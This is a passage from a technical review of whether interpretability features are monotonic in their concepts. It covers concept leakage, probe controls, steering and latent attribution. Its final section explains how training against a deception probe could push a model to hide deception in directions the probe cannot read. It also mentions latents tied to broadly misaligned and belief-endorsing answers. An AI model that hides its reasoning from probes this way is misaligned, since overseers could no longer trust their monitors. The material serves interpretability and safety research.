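(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

If the latent stops activating on the faint smile, its score rises to 0.9. It would then have a clearer meaning but would no longer distinguish a faint smile from no smile.

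The experimental results are consistent with the aim of one meaning per latent. For one type of SAE on features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514. For SAEs on a different vision model, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to their most common class rose from 15% to 72%.

*MonoLoss* also shows images that activate a latent strongly, moderately and weakly. Without the loss, one latent responded strongly to polar bears and ice but weakly to sports and food. With the loss, the images were mostly of bears at every strength. This makes the latent easier to read as a measure of degree, because its weak activations no longer come from unrelated subjects. But if a bear is equally present in all the images, the activation must vary with something else, perhaps the bear's pose or the model's confidence.

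The loss may also make some units respond to far fewer images. When *MonoLoss* used it to fine-tune an image classifier, the unit ranked tenth for monotonicity responded to 73 images, while the tenth-ranked unit without the loss responded to 2,837. We would expect this if the loss stopped units from responding to weak examples of a concept, but it doesn't prove that, because the two units may represent different concepts.

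### MoRFI

*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) tests explicitly for monotonicity. It selects SAE latents whose average activation rises or falls steadily as the data used to fine-tune the model varies.

Researchers studied why language models recall facts less well after fine-tuning on facts that were new to them. They fine-tuned three open models on seven mixtures of questions and answers, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were new. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33% of test questions correctly after training on known facts alone and 18% after training on new facts alone.

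The selection works as follows.

1. Run the same set of questions through all the fine-tuned models and record the activation of each latent.
2. Draw a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and average each latent's activation over it for each of the seven mixtures.
3. Keep the latents whose averages show a significant trend by both Spearman's correlation and the Mann-Kendall test, which uses the same count of ordered pairs as Kendall's correlation.
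4. Among these, pick the 1,000 with the largest rise and the 1,000 with the largest fall between the first mixture and the last.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 random samples, and retain only the latents picked every time.

This left between 160 and 713 latents for each direction of change. Seven mixtures form 21 pairs, and the Mann-Kendall test at the 5% level allows up to three pairs to be out of order, so a latent can pass without rising at every step.

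By the earlier definition, a feature is monotonic in a concept if f(c, s) rises with c in a fixed model. Here the questions are fixed and the model changes. Two Llama latents illustrate the difference. According to Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, one relates to geographic locations and regions, and the other to locations, cities and countries. As the share of unknown facts increases, the first latent falls and the second rises. Neither trend shows whether the latent is higher on texts that are more about geography.

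The trend test adds information that a simple comparison of extremes lacks. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues ranked latents solely by the difference between the models trained on 0% and 100% unknown facts, only 18 to 41% of the selected latents matched those the trend test chose. Most of the top latents that only the simpler ranking chose did not improve accuracy when the researchers altered them in the running model.

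A researcher could adapt the procedure to a concept in the input by keeping one model and replacing the seven mixtures with seven sets of emails, from least to most polite. The Tylenol experiment had this form on a small scale, with one message and several doses. The procedure averages over each set before testing the trend, so passing would show only that a latent is monotonic on average. The pixel sum's averages are in perfect order, for example, yet it misorders 23% of ranked pairs. To test whether the latent also orders individual emails, the researcher would have to count the pairs it misorders, including pairs in which both emails are polite.

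## Other information carried by a monotonic feature

A monotonic feature can still carry information about factors other than its concept. This concept leakage occurs even in networks trained on correct concept labels, and even when nothing in their training rewarded it.

### Telling odd from even with detectors for 4 and 5

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a small network to output two probabilities, that a digit is a 4 and that it is a 5. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The images for this second task included no 4s or 5s, and half were odd.

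The correct answer to both "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" was therefore no for every image, so the true concept labels can't help with the task. A classifier that used only those labels would be right 50% of the time, but the second network was right on 69% of new images.

The first network was not trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones, because its training ended before that task began. But it outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It might give a 9 that resembles a 4 a probability of 3%, and a 0 a probability of 0.01%. As Mahinpei and colleagues explain, the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries information about images that are clearly not 4s. The output for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone predicts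 odd or even with 86% accuracy.

All of this can happen without the detectors putting any pair in the wrong order, because the concept of being a 4 is either present or absent, as in the example of c + s.

In another test, the inputs were points in a plane that belonged to three groups, and the task was to answer a separate yes-or-no question. Predictions from the true group labels were 74.5% accurate, while predictions from the outputs of a network trained only to recognise the groups were 95.9% accurate. The original coordinates gave 99.3%, so the network had preserved most of the information. Squeezing its outputs into the range from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depended on a design choice unrelated to the concepts.

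### Two accounts of leakage

In their 2022 paper on GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to a shift between training and test data. They repeated the MNIST experiment with a concept network trained only on 4s and 5s, then tested it on the other eight digits. Its outputs still carry information about the unfamiliar digits because the factors that varied in training and those that stayed fixed are statistically dependent. Marconato and colleagues argue that more labels for 4s and 5s make leakage worse, because the better the features match the familiar factors, the more information they carry about the unfamiliar ones.

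But leakage can also occur without a shift. Suppose a network has one feature for fur and one for a tail. Cats and dogs usually have both, so if a classifier can tell them apart from these two features, the features must carry something else. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a more general account, in which leakage is a failure to separate a concept from the other factors. To measure it, they choose a label Y that depends only on the other factors, and set those factors independently of the concept. The leakage Λ is then

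(average log-likelihood of Y under the best predictor that uses the features) − (the same for the best predictor that doesn't).

For odd and even digits, a predictor without the features can only give each answer a probability of 50%. Λ is positive if a predictor with the features can do better.

Zero leakage (Λ = 0) applies only to the chosen label, Y. If a size feature also carries the ball's brightness, Λ is still zero when Y is an unrelated property such as background colour. Marconato and colleagues conclude that zero leakage means the features contain no information about the other factors, but they apply the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. The inequality guarantees that a feature has *at most* as much information about Y as about the factors that determine Y, so the feature may contain a lot of information about those factors and none about Y.

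### Why alignment excludes leakage

The 2023 work also proves that aligned features don't leak. For the size of a ball, the argument is as follows.

1. By D1, the no-mixing condition, the size feature is μ(c, N), where c is the size and N is independent noise.
2. The label Y depends only on the other factors, s.
3. The test sets s independently of c, so the feature and Y are independent, and seeing the feature can't improve a prediction of Y.

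The argument never uses D2, the monotonicity condition. The scrambled feature violates D2 but leaks nothing, because it depends only on size.

Monotonicity without D1 does not prevent a feature from carrying other information. For example, let f = c + s, where c and s are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This feature increases with c at every value of s, but if we guess that s is above 0.5 whenever f is above 1, we are right 75% of the time.

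For the digit detectors, D1 would require the "4" feature to respond the same way to a 3 and an 8, apart from noise, but training a detector to separate 4s from other digits doesn't require this.

Setting s independently matters in the third step because even a perfect size feature predicts brightness in a collection where large balls tend to be bright.

### The GlanceNets experiments

A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder trained with concept labels. Marconato and colleagues added two checks for unfamiliar inputs. The network rejects an image if its decoder reconstructs the image badly, or if the image's features lie too far from the typical features of every known class. Each check accepts 95% of the training images, so at least 90% pass both.

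The leakage tests used MNIST and dSprites. In the dSprites test, the concept networks learned shape, size and rotation from images with the shape near the centre. A classifier then used the frozen features to tell whether a shape was towards the top right or the bottom left. The table gives leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so 28% means an accuracy of 64%, and 98% means 99%.

| Leakage | Concept bottleneck model | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
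|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| dSprites, position | 80% | 98% | Negligible |

Rejection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the MNIST test images, and Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected image a random answer. If leakage on the remaining 15% had been the same as without rejection, total leakage would have been 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%.

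Rejecting inputs doesn't change the features, so anyone who reads them before the checks can still recover the hidden information. Rejection also can't stop leakage on familiar inputs, which pass the checks. The network may reject up to 10% of ordinary images, as well as shapes that have a clear size but lie in a corner.

In a separate comparison, Marconato and colleagues measured alignment by DCI with a linear regressor. GlanceNets scored higher than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 cases (three datasets, each with five amounts of concept labelling), and accuracy was comparable in 14. In 2022 the researchers concluded from the leakage tests that alignment alone does not prevent leakage, but in 2023 they proved that it does. The two claims are compatible because the proof requires D1 to hold on the images used in the leakage test, and a network that satisfies D1 on centred shapes may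 violate it on shapes in the corners.

### Remedies and their cost

If a model relies on leaked information, removing the leak lowers its accuracy. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, the task is to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the model has concept labels only for the signs of the first two. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third. A model without leakage can therefore be right at most 75% of the time.

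The bottleneck model exceeded 90% accuracy with only two features. Each feature predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, when it should have done no better than chance (0.5). Any remedy that fully removed this leak would reduce accuracy by at least 15 percentage points.

One proposed remedy is to add an unlabelled feature to hold the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed high, but the two labelled features still predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of nearly 0.7. The extra feature's AUROC averaged 0.4, varying by about 0.4 between runs. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking can be reversed, so the extra feature probably captured the missing sign in some runs. But nothing in the loss required the other two features to stop encoding it.

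Making features uncorrelated doesn't stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which decorrelates features, on a task with the digits 1, 2 and 3 as concepts. They could still predict each concept from any part of the representation. One quantity can completely determine another without being correlated with it. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its correlation with x² is zero.

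A more drastic remedy is to round each feature to 0 or 1 before the classifier sees it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to "soft" concepts, the unrounded probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much rounding hurts classification, using meaningless concepts. They divided the space of MNIST images with random planes, and each concept was which side of one plane an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

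| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 concepts, using hard yes-or-no values lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points, to 78%. These meaningless answers still allow this accuracy because together they describe the image in some detail. Rounding also discards the degree of a concept, so a rounded size feature shows only whether a ball's size is above some cut-off.

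An invariance penalty can keep the degree. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise whatever part of a feature its concept can't predict. For a continuous concept c, their penalty is proportional to the average of

(f(x) − 3c)²,

where x is the input. This is zero only if the feature rises in a straight line with the concept and ignores everything else, so the penalty also enforces monotonicity. The matched-pair penalty needs no labels for degree, but it leaves the shape of the dependence on c open.

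Almudévar and colleagues also add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, which helps against small leaks. Suppose another factor has two equally likely values, and switching between them shifts the feature by 0.1. Even someone who knows c can then guess that factor correctly from a single noisy reading only 52% of the time.

However, if the concept is labelled only as present or absent, the penalty pulls the feature towards 3 for every input with the concept and −3 for every input without it. Mildly polite and extremely polite emails then have the same target, so the penalty removes information about the degree of politeness along with the leak.

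### Measuring leakage in trained models

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a feature reveals about the task than its true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score for a feature f, with true concept c and task label y, is

max(0, (I(f; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is. A second score, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison between pairs of features. Subtracting the information in the true concept allows for correlations that are already in the data.

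Suppose s is independent of the concept c, and the label is whether s is above its median. The concept then carries no information about the label, but the present-or-absent feature c + s determines it, so the leakage score is 1, the maximum. The feature's AUROC for the concept is also at its maximum of 1. The scrambled feature isn't monotonic, but its leakage score is 0. Researchers therefore have to test for leakage and monotonicity separately.

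The subtraction can also hide a leak. If the true concept supplies 50% of the information about the label, and a poorly trained feature captures only 30% but leaks another 20%, the score is zero.

Parisini and colleagues compared two models on 3D Shapes that differed in how heavily training weighted the concept labels. Both predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on correct concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The worse model relied on extra information in its features that the correct values don't contain. Across eight datasets, this loss of accuracy correlated with the concepts-task leakage score, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

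A heavier weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and too heavy a weight made the models learn the task badly. The scores can help a researcher choose the weight. Mahinpei and colleagues had suggested minimising the mutual information between features during training, but only for concepts believed to be independent. If size and brightness are correlated in the data, minimising the mutual information between their features would penalise correct features.

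Most of these tests use synthetic data or small image sets. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes another measure based on information theory and tests it only on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the scores from Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of model, with one training run each.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
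| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM, which uses a list of numbers for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two newer designs with the highest scores leak about twice as much task information as the ordinary bottleneck model, though we can't tell from a single run how stable the difference is. ECBM's score is close to zero because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its features therefore don't need to carry extra information for the task, but they also don't explain its predictions.

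### When extra information is useful

Some leakage helps. Parisini and colleagues point out that a feature carrying information about another concept can act as a backup when the network gets that concept wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that leakage can also reveal a badly chosen set of concepts. If soft concepts predict the task much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or may need splitting into finer ones, which an expert could help define.

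This is a good reason to measure leakage, but a weaker reason to leave it in a model that people rely on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts such as tumour grade, which doctors judge from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model may learn to store this in the feature for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly overwrites the information about spread, and the recommendation can change for a reason unrelated to grade.

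A feature can also have a positive leakage score because it carries the degree of a concept. Suppose people label emails only as polite or impolite, and the task is to predict which ones get a friendly reply. If very polite emails get more friendly replies than mildly polite ones, a feature that follows the degree of politeness predicts the replies better than the labels do, so its leakage score is positive. If people instead labelled each email with its exact degree of politeness, the same feature would have a score of zero.

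## Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can increase with a concept, carry no other information, and still have no effect on the model's answers. The definitions of monotonicity concern only the layers that compute the feature, but the later layers determine whether the answers depend on it.

### Probes, auxiliary losses and bottlenecks

A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. If the probe's output rises with politeness, the activations contain enough information to rank texts by politeness, and a simple formula can extract it. The later layers may extract this information with a different formula, or may not use it at all.

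An auxiliary loss is an extra objective that researchers add to the main one during training, such as the pairwise logistic loss on one hidden unit. Its gradients change the layers before the unit, so a monotonic unit shows that training put an ordered feature there. A probe on a copy trained without the extra loss would show whether the concept was readable anyway. But the auxiliary loss has no gradient for the layers after the unit, so it doesn't train them to use the feature.

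A bottleneck model computes every prediction from its features alone, so predictions depend on the features as a group. A single feature can still have a weight of zero, and the predictions may depend on leaked information instead of the concept.

| Where the feature is | What its monotonicity shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen model | The concept can be read from the activations | Whether the model reads it |
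| Unit with an auxiliary loss | Training produced an ordered feature there | Whether later layers use it |
| Bottleneck | Predictions depend on the features, which include an ordered one | How much this feature matters, and whether through its concept |

A bottleneck supports this conclusion only for predictions that pass through it. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues attach one to the last layer of a language model and train it to predict how the model will behave, for example whether it will refuse a request. They prove that the bottleneck recovers the concepts that determine the behaviour, up to order and scaling, under assumptions about how few of them must change to change the behaviour. On artificial data with two linearly mixed factors, its features had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. But the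 language model's text doesn't pass through the bottleneck, so changing a feature there changes the prediction but not the model's answer.

### A monotonic feature with no effect

Suppose a network decides whether a ball on a black background is large. Its last hidden layer has two units. The first, u₁, equals the radius in tens of pixels, and the second, u₂, equals the sum of the pixel values. The output is "large" if

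0·u₁ + 1·u₂ > 1,000.

The unit u₁ orders all pairs of balls by size and carries no information about brightness, so it meets every definition of monotonicity in this report, but it has no effect on the output. The network classifies the earlier dim ball of radius 30 as small because its pixel sum is 848, and the bright ball of radius 20 as large because its sum is 1,131. Someone who looked only at u₁ would conclude that the network classifies size correctly.

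Ordinary training could produce this network. If every ball with a task label had brightness 0.5, the pixel sum would exceed 1,000 whenever the radius was above about 25 pixels, so the output would be right on all the training data. An auxiliary loss on pairs with varied brightness could make u₁ perfect, but neither loss would then push the output to switch from u₂ to u₁.

### Random labels and random networks

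A monotonic probe may not even show that the model represents the concept in any useful sense. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to rank 1,000 emails by politeness, using activations with 4,096 entries. If the emails' activations are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the entries will produce any 1,000 values we choose, including a random ranking. A perfect ranking of the training emails is therefore no evidence that the model represents politeness. A good ranking of new emails is better evidence, but the probe may rely on something else that recurs across emails, such as the sender.

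Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

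| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was no better than the linear one on real tags, but it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

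*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" one fixed tag, when in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used representations from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

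A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states associated with success from those associated with failure. Because success rates differ by position in the text, a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For politeness, a researcher could give each sender a random politeness score and check whether the same kind of probe also learns that ranking.

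Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a similar check, because they can find describable latents in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

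They scored 100 latents from each SAE by how well a language model's description of the latent predicted which tokens activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Latents in trained networks also responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

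A latent that is active only on the word "please" would probably be more active, on average, on polite emails than on rude ones. A random network can have such a latent, because its activations still differ from word to word. A latent can therefore increase with a concept on average because of the words in the text, even if the network has not learned to represent the concept.

### Removing, setting and scaling a feature

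Controls can't show whether a model uses what a probe reads. For that, a researcher changes the feature while the model is running and watches the output. Let h be the activations and w a direction of length 1, so that the feature is h·w. There are three basic operations:

- Removing the feature replaces h with h − (h·w)w.
- Setting it to a value v replaces h with h + (v − h·w)w.
- Scaling it by k replaces h with h + (k − 1)(h·w)w.

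Scaling has no effect where the feature is zero, so researchers often *steer* instead, which means adding the same multiple of w to the activations whatever the feature's value.

A model may still use a unit even if removing that unit doesn't change the output. Suppose two units both equal the radius and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other has the same value, but removing both reduces the output to zero.

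Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that this matters in practice. Jiang tested small networks trained on tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested, a graded concept, and telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Jiang removed the one direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer trained on brackets, both probes were 100% accurate. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

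Removing one direction reduced the bracket model's task accuracy by almost a third, but had almost no effect on accuracy in the odd-even task. Neither result shows whether the model needs the concept, since the concept was still present after the removal. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative task accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. The models therefore relied on the information the probes had detected for most of their task accuracy, even though removing a single direction had suggested otherwise.

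This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but it has two limits. Information that the model encodes nonlinearly could survive the procedure. Also, in every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe read the concept best came several layers after the one where erasing the concept did the most damage, so the most accurate monotonic probe may be reading a later layer than the one where the model uses the concept.

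### How the output responds to strength

If a feature stands for politeness, each increase in it should make the output more polite. This is a second kind of monotonicity, from the feature to the concept in the output, and it doesn't follow from the first.

The simplest theory predicts that a concept's probability rises steadily with steering strength and then flattens. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that the model's log-odds for a concept are a weighted sum of its activations. Adding m times the concept's direction to the activations then adds a·m to the log-odds, for some constant a. If the log-odds start at −4 and a is 1, the probability is 2% without steering, 50% at m = 4 and 98% at m = 8. Beyond that, the probability can hardly rise because it can't exceed 1, although steering still affects the log-odds as strongly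 as before.

Individual words behave differently from the concept as a whole. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words. Steering with strength α adds α·M to a word's score, where M measures how much more likely the word is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. The logarithm of the word's probability then changes at the rate

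M − (the average of M over all words, weighted by their current probabilities).

As α grows, probability moves to words with a high M, so the average M rises. A word's probability increases until the average exceeds the word's own M, and then decreases. In the following invented example, M is 0 for "the", 1 for "thanks" and 2 for "grateful".

| Strength α | "the" | "thanks" | "grateful" | Both polite words |
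|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.1% | 82.4% | 97.5% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their model, stronger steering always raises the total probability of words for the target concept, but the probability of most single words rises and then falls. A researcher who measured politeness only by the word "thanks" would therefore conclude that strong steering backfires, even though polite words as a group keep becoming more likely. They found the same patterns in eleven language models, though the curve for the concept was only "mostly sigmoidal", and some models began repeating punctuation.

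Real transformers also rescale their activations before producing an output. If the added vector is very large, almost nothing of the original activations remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output stops depending on the prompt. A stronger intervention then has no further effect, and we can learn nothing from the response about how the model uses the feature on ordinary text.

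In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and formatting styles, at strengths from 1 to 20. Another language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. For most behaviours, the scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout and approached zero. Incoherent text is unlikely to score highly for any trait, so the scores may have fallen because the output broke down, not because the direction's meaning reversed. In the experiment with the "anger" direction in Claude, by contrast, strong steering produced a coherent but counterproductive action.

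Bas and Novak also found that the separation between examples with and without a behaviour did not predict success at steering (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045). They measured separation as the size of an average difference, which isn't the same as accuracy at ordering pairs, but the result is another reason not to predict a feature's influence on the model from how well it can be read.

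All these curves are averages, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the average response at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and the share of inputs on which steering moves the model the wrong way. These two measures differ in the same way as average and all-else-equal monotonicity.

### Features with the opposite effect

Sometimes the average itself goes the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) took the average difference between activations with and without a concept for each attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between tokens. They tested how well this average detected the concept, then added it to the running model at more than 40 strengths.

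In one attention head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the direction for seeking wealth detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97. Yet when Torop and colleagues added this direction to steer the model, its preference for wealth-seeking answers fell with each increase in strength (Spearman correlation −1). They had excluded strengths at which the model gave more invalid answers than usual or chose the same option more than 80% of the time, so a general breakdown in the model's answers is unlikely to explain the fall.

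A thermostat shows how this is possible. Its thermometer reading rises with the temperature of the room, which makes it an excellent feature for measuring that temperature. But if someone raises the reading by warming the thermometer with a candle, the heating switches off and the room gets colder.

It is unknown whether language models contain feedback of this kind. Torop and colleagues found that steering along an inverted direction made later heads look as if the concept were absent, but they treat this as a symptom, not an explanation. The sign of this effect distinguished inverted from regular directions with 81% accuracy, and using it to decide whether to add or subtract a direction improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 tests.

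The study found inverted directions in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. But it picked only the three strongest inverted and three strongest regular directions for each combination, so the results don't show how common either kind is. The 45 regular directions are evidence for monotonic features, because they both detected their concept and increased it when added.

### Directions for reading and for writing

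Even without feedback, the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for writing it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a model in which the activations are

x = αs + βd.

Here α is the strength of the concept, s is the direction along which the network writes it, and d is a *distractor*, the direction of something unrelated whose strength is β. A reading direction w should return α regardless of β, so it must satisfy w·s = 1 and w·d = 0.

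Suppose the network writes size along s = (1, 0) and brightness along d = (1, 1). An input with size α and brightness β then has activations (α + β, β). The right direction for reading size is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves α. Reading along s would give α + β, which mixes size with brightness.

Because w = (1, −1) = 2s − d, steering by adding w raises size by 2 and lowers brightness by 1. Only adding s changes size alone. The probe measures size perfectly, but its weights point partly away from brightness to cancel it out, so steering along them also lowers brightness.

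Doumanoglou and colleagues use an existing formula to get from a reading to a writing direction:

s = cov(x, z) / var(z),

where z = w·x is the probe's output. In the example, this gives (1, 0), provided that size and brightness are independent. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it gives s + 0.5d, so steering would also raise the brightness. Confounding in the data therefore causes the same trouble for interventions as for averages.

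If a concept is labeled only as present or absent, using the label as z in this formula gives the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Torop and colleagues used this kind of direction, so steering along a probe's weights can't explain their inverted directions.

### Finding latents that matter

An SAE may have millions of latents, too many to steer one by one. Researchers often start with the latents whose activations differ most between two models or two sets of texts, but a large difference doesn't imply a large effect. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers instead estimated each latent's effect with

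attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

Here a is the model's activations on a prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on a particular answer. The attribution approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the activations had their average value along d. Suppose one latent is 5 above its average with a gradient of −0.01, and another is 1 above its average with a gradient of −0.2. Their attributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so the less active latent matters more to the answer.

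Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They took 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and picked the 100 latents whose attribution differed most within the pairs. For comparison, they picked 100 latents by difference in activation. When used for steering, more of the latents picked by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same held in a second case, with 148 pairs from a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

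The top latent was the same in both cases. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any latent tested. It is most active on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. The text that activates the latent therefore roughly matches its effect on the model's output, although one would not have guessed from either that it also makes a model endorse users' beliefs.

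Attribution is still an approximation, because it assumes the gradient stays constant between a and ā. Where the response has flattened, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the latent would have a large effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used steering as a separate check.

An intervention can also have a significant effect that isn't the intended one. Vicentino found a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that separates entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Steering with that latent alone, to make the model decline questions it can't answer, did not change how well its refusals matched its knowledge. Removing 200 latents together, 0.3% of the total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing 200 random ones.

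Another language model, Claude, checked the answers and found that this apparent success had made them less accurate. On entities the model was supposed to know, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Vicentino concludes that the intervention makes the model invent answers and doesn't improve its ability to distinguish known from unknown entities. The comparison with random latents had shown that these 200 affected the model's behavior, but not how. Since only 8% of answers were correct before the intervention, the label "known" may also have been a poor measure of knowledge.

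By contrast, a latent for coffee in Llama 3.1 8B passed both kinds of test. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) sorted sentences into four groups by how closely they related to coffee, and the latent's average activation increased with relatedness from group to group. Amplifying it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to coffee, and reversing its sign removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

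Another latent, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. The effect matched what the latent responded to, but the label was wrong. Ronge and colleagues also report that steering worked best in middle layers, had little influence in late ones and caused chaotic output in early ones. They tested selected examples, which show that one feature can both follow and influence a concept but not how often this happens.

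### Training on the measure

Training a model to have monotonic features does not ensure that it uses them, because a loss on a feature constrains only that feature. In the ball network, the auxiliary loss on u₁ could reach its minimum while the output still depended on the pixel sum in u₂. The lower loss would then look like progress in interpretability, even though the network computed its output in the same way as before.

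The danger is greater when training penalises a concept. Suppose a probe measures deception along a direction w, and developers penalise high readings. The penalty's gradient pushes the activations away from w but has no component perpendicular to w. If deception helps with the main task, the network can lower the penalty by encoding deception in a perpendicular direction, where later layers can still learn to read it. The probe's readings would then fall even though the model was just as deceptive. Jiang's results suggest that such a copy often exists already, since new probes recovered the concept after the original direction was gone.

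Some AI safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. They argue that optimisation gradually makes any such tool useless, and that limiting training to the parts of the gradient people understand only moves the optimisation pressure to the parts they don't.

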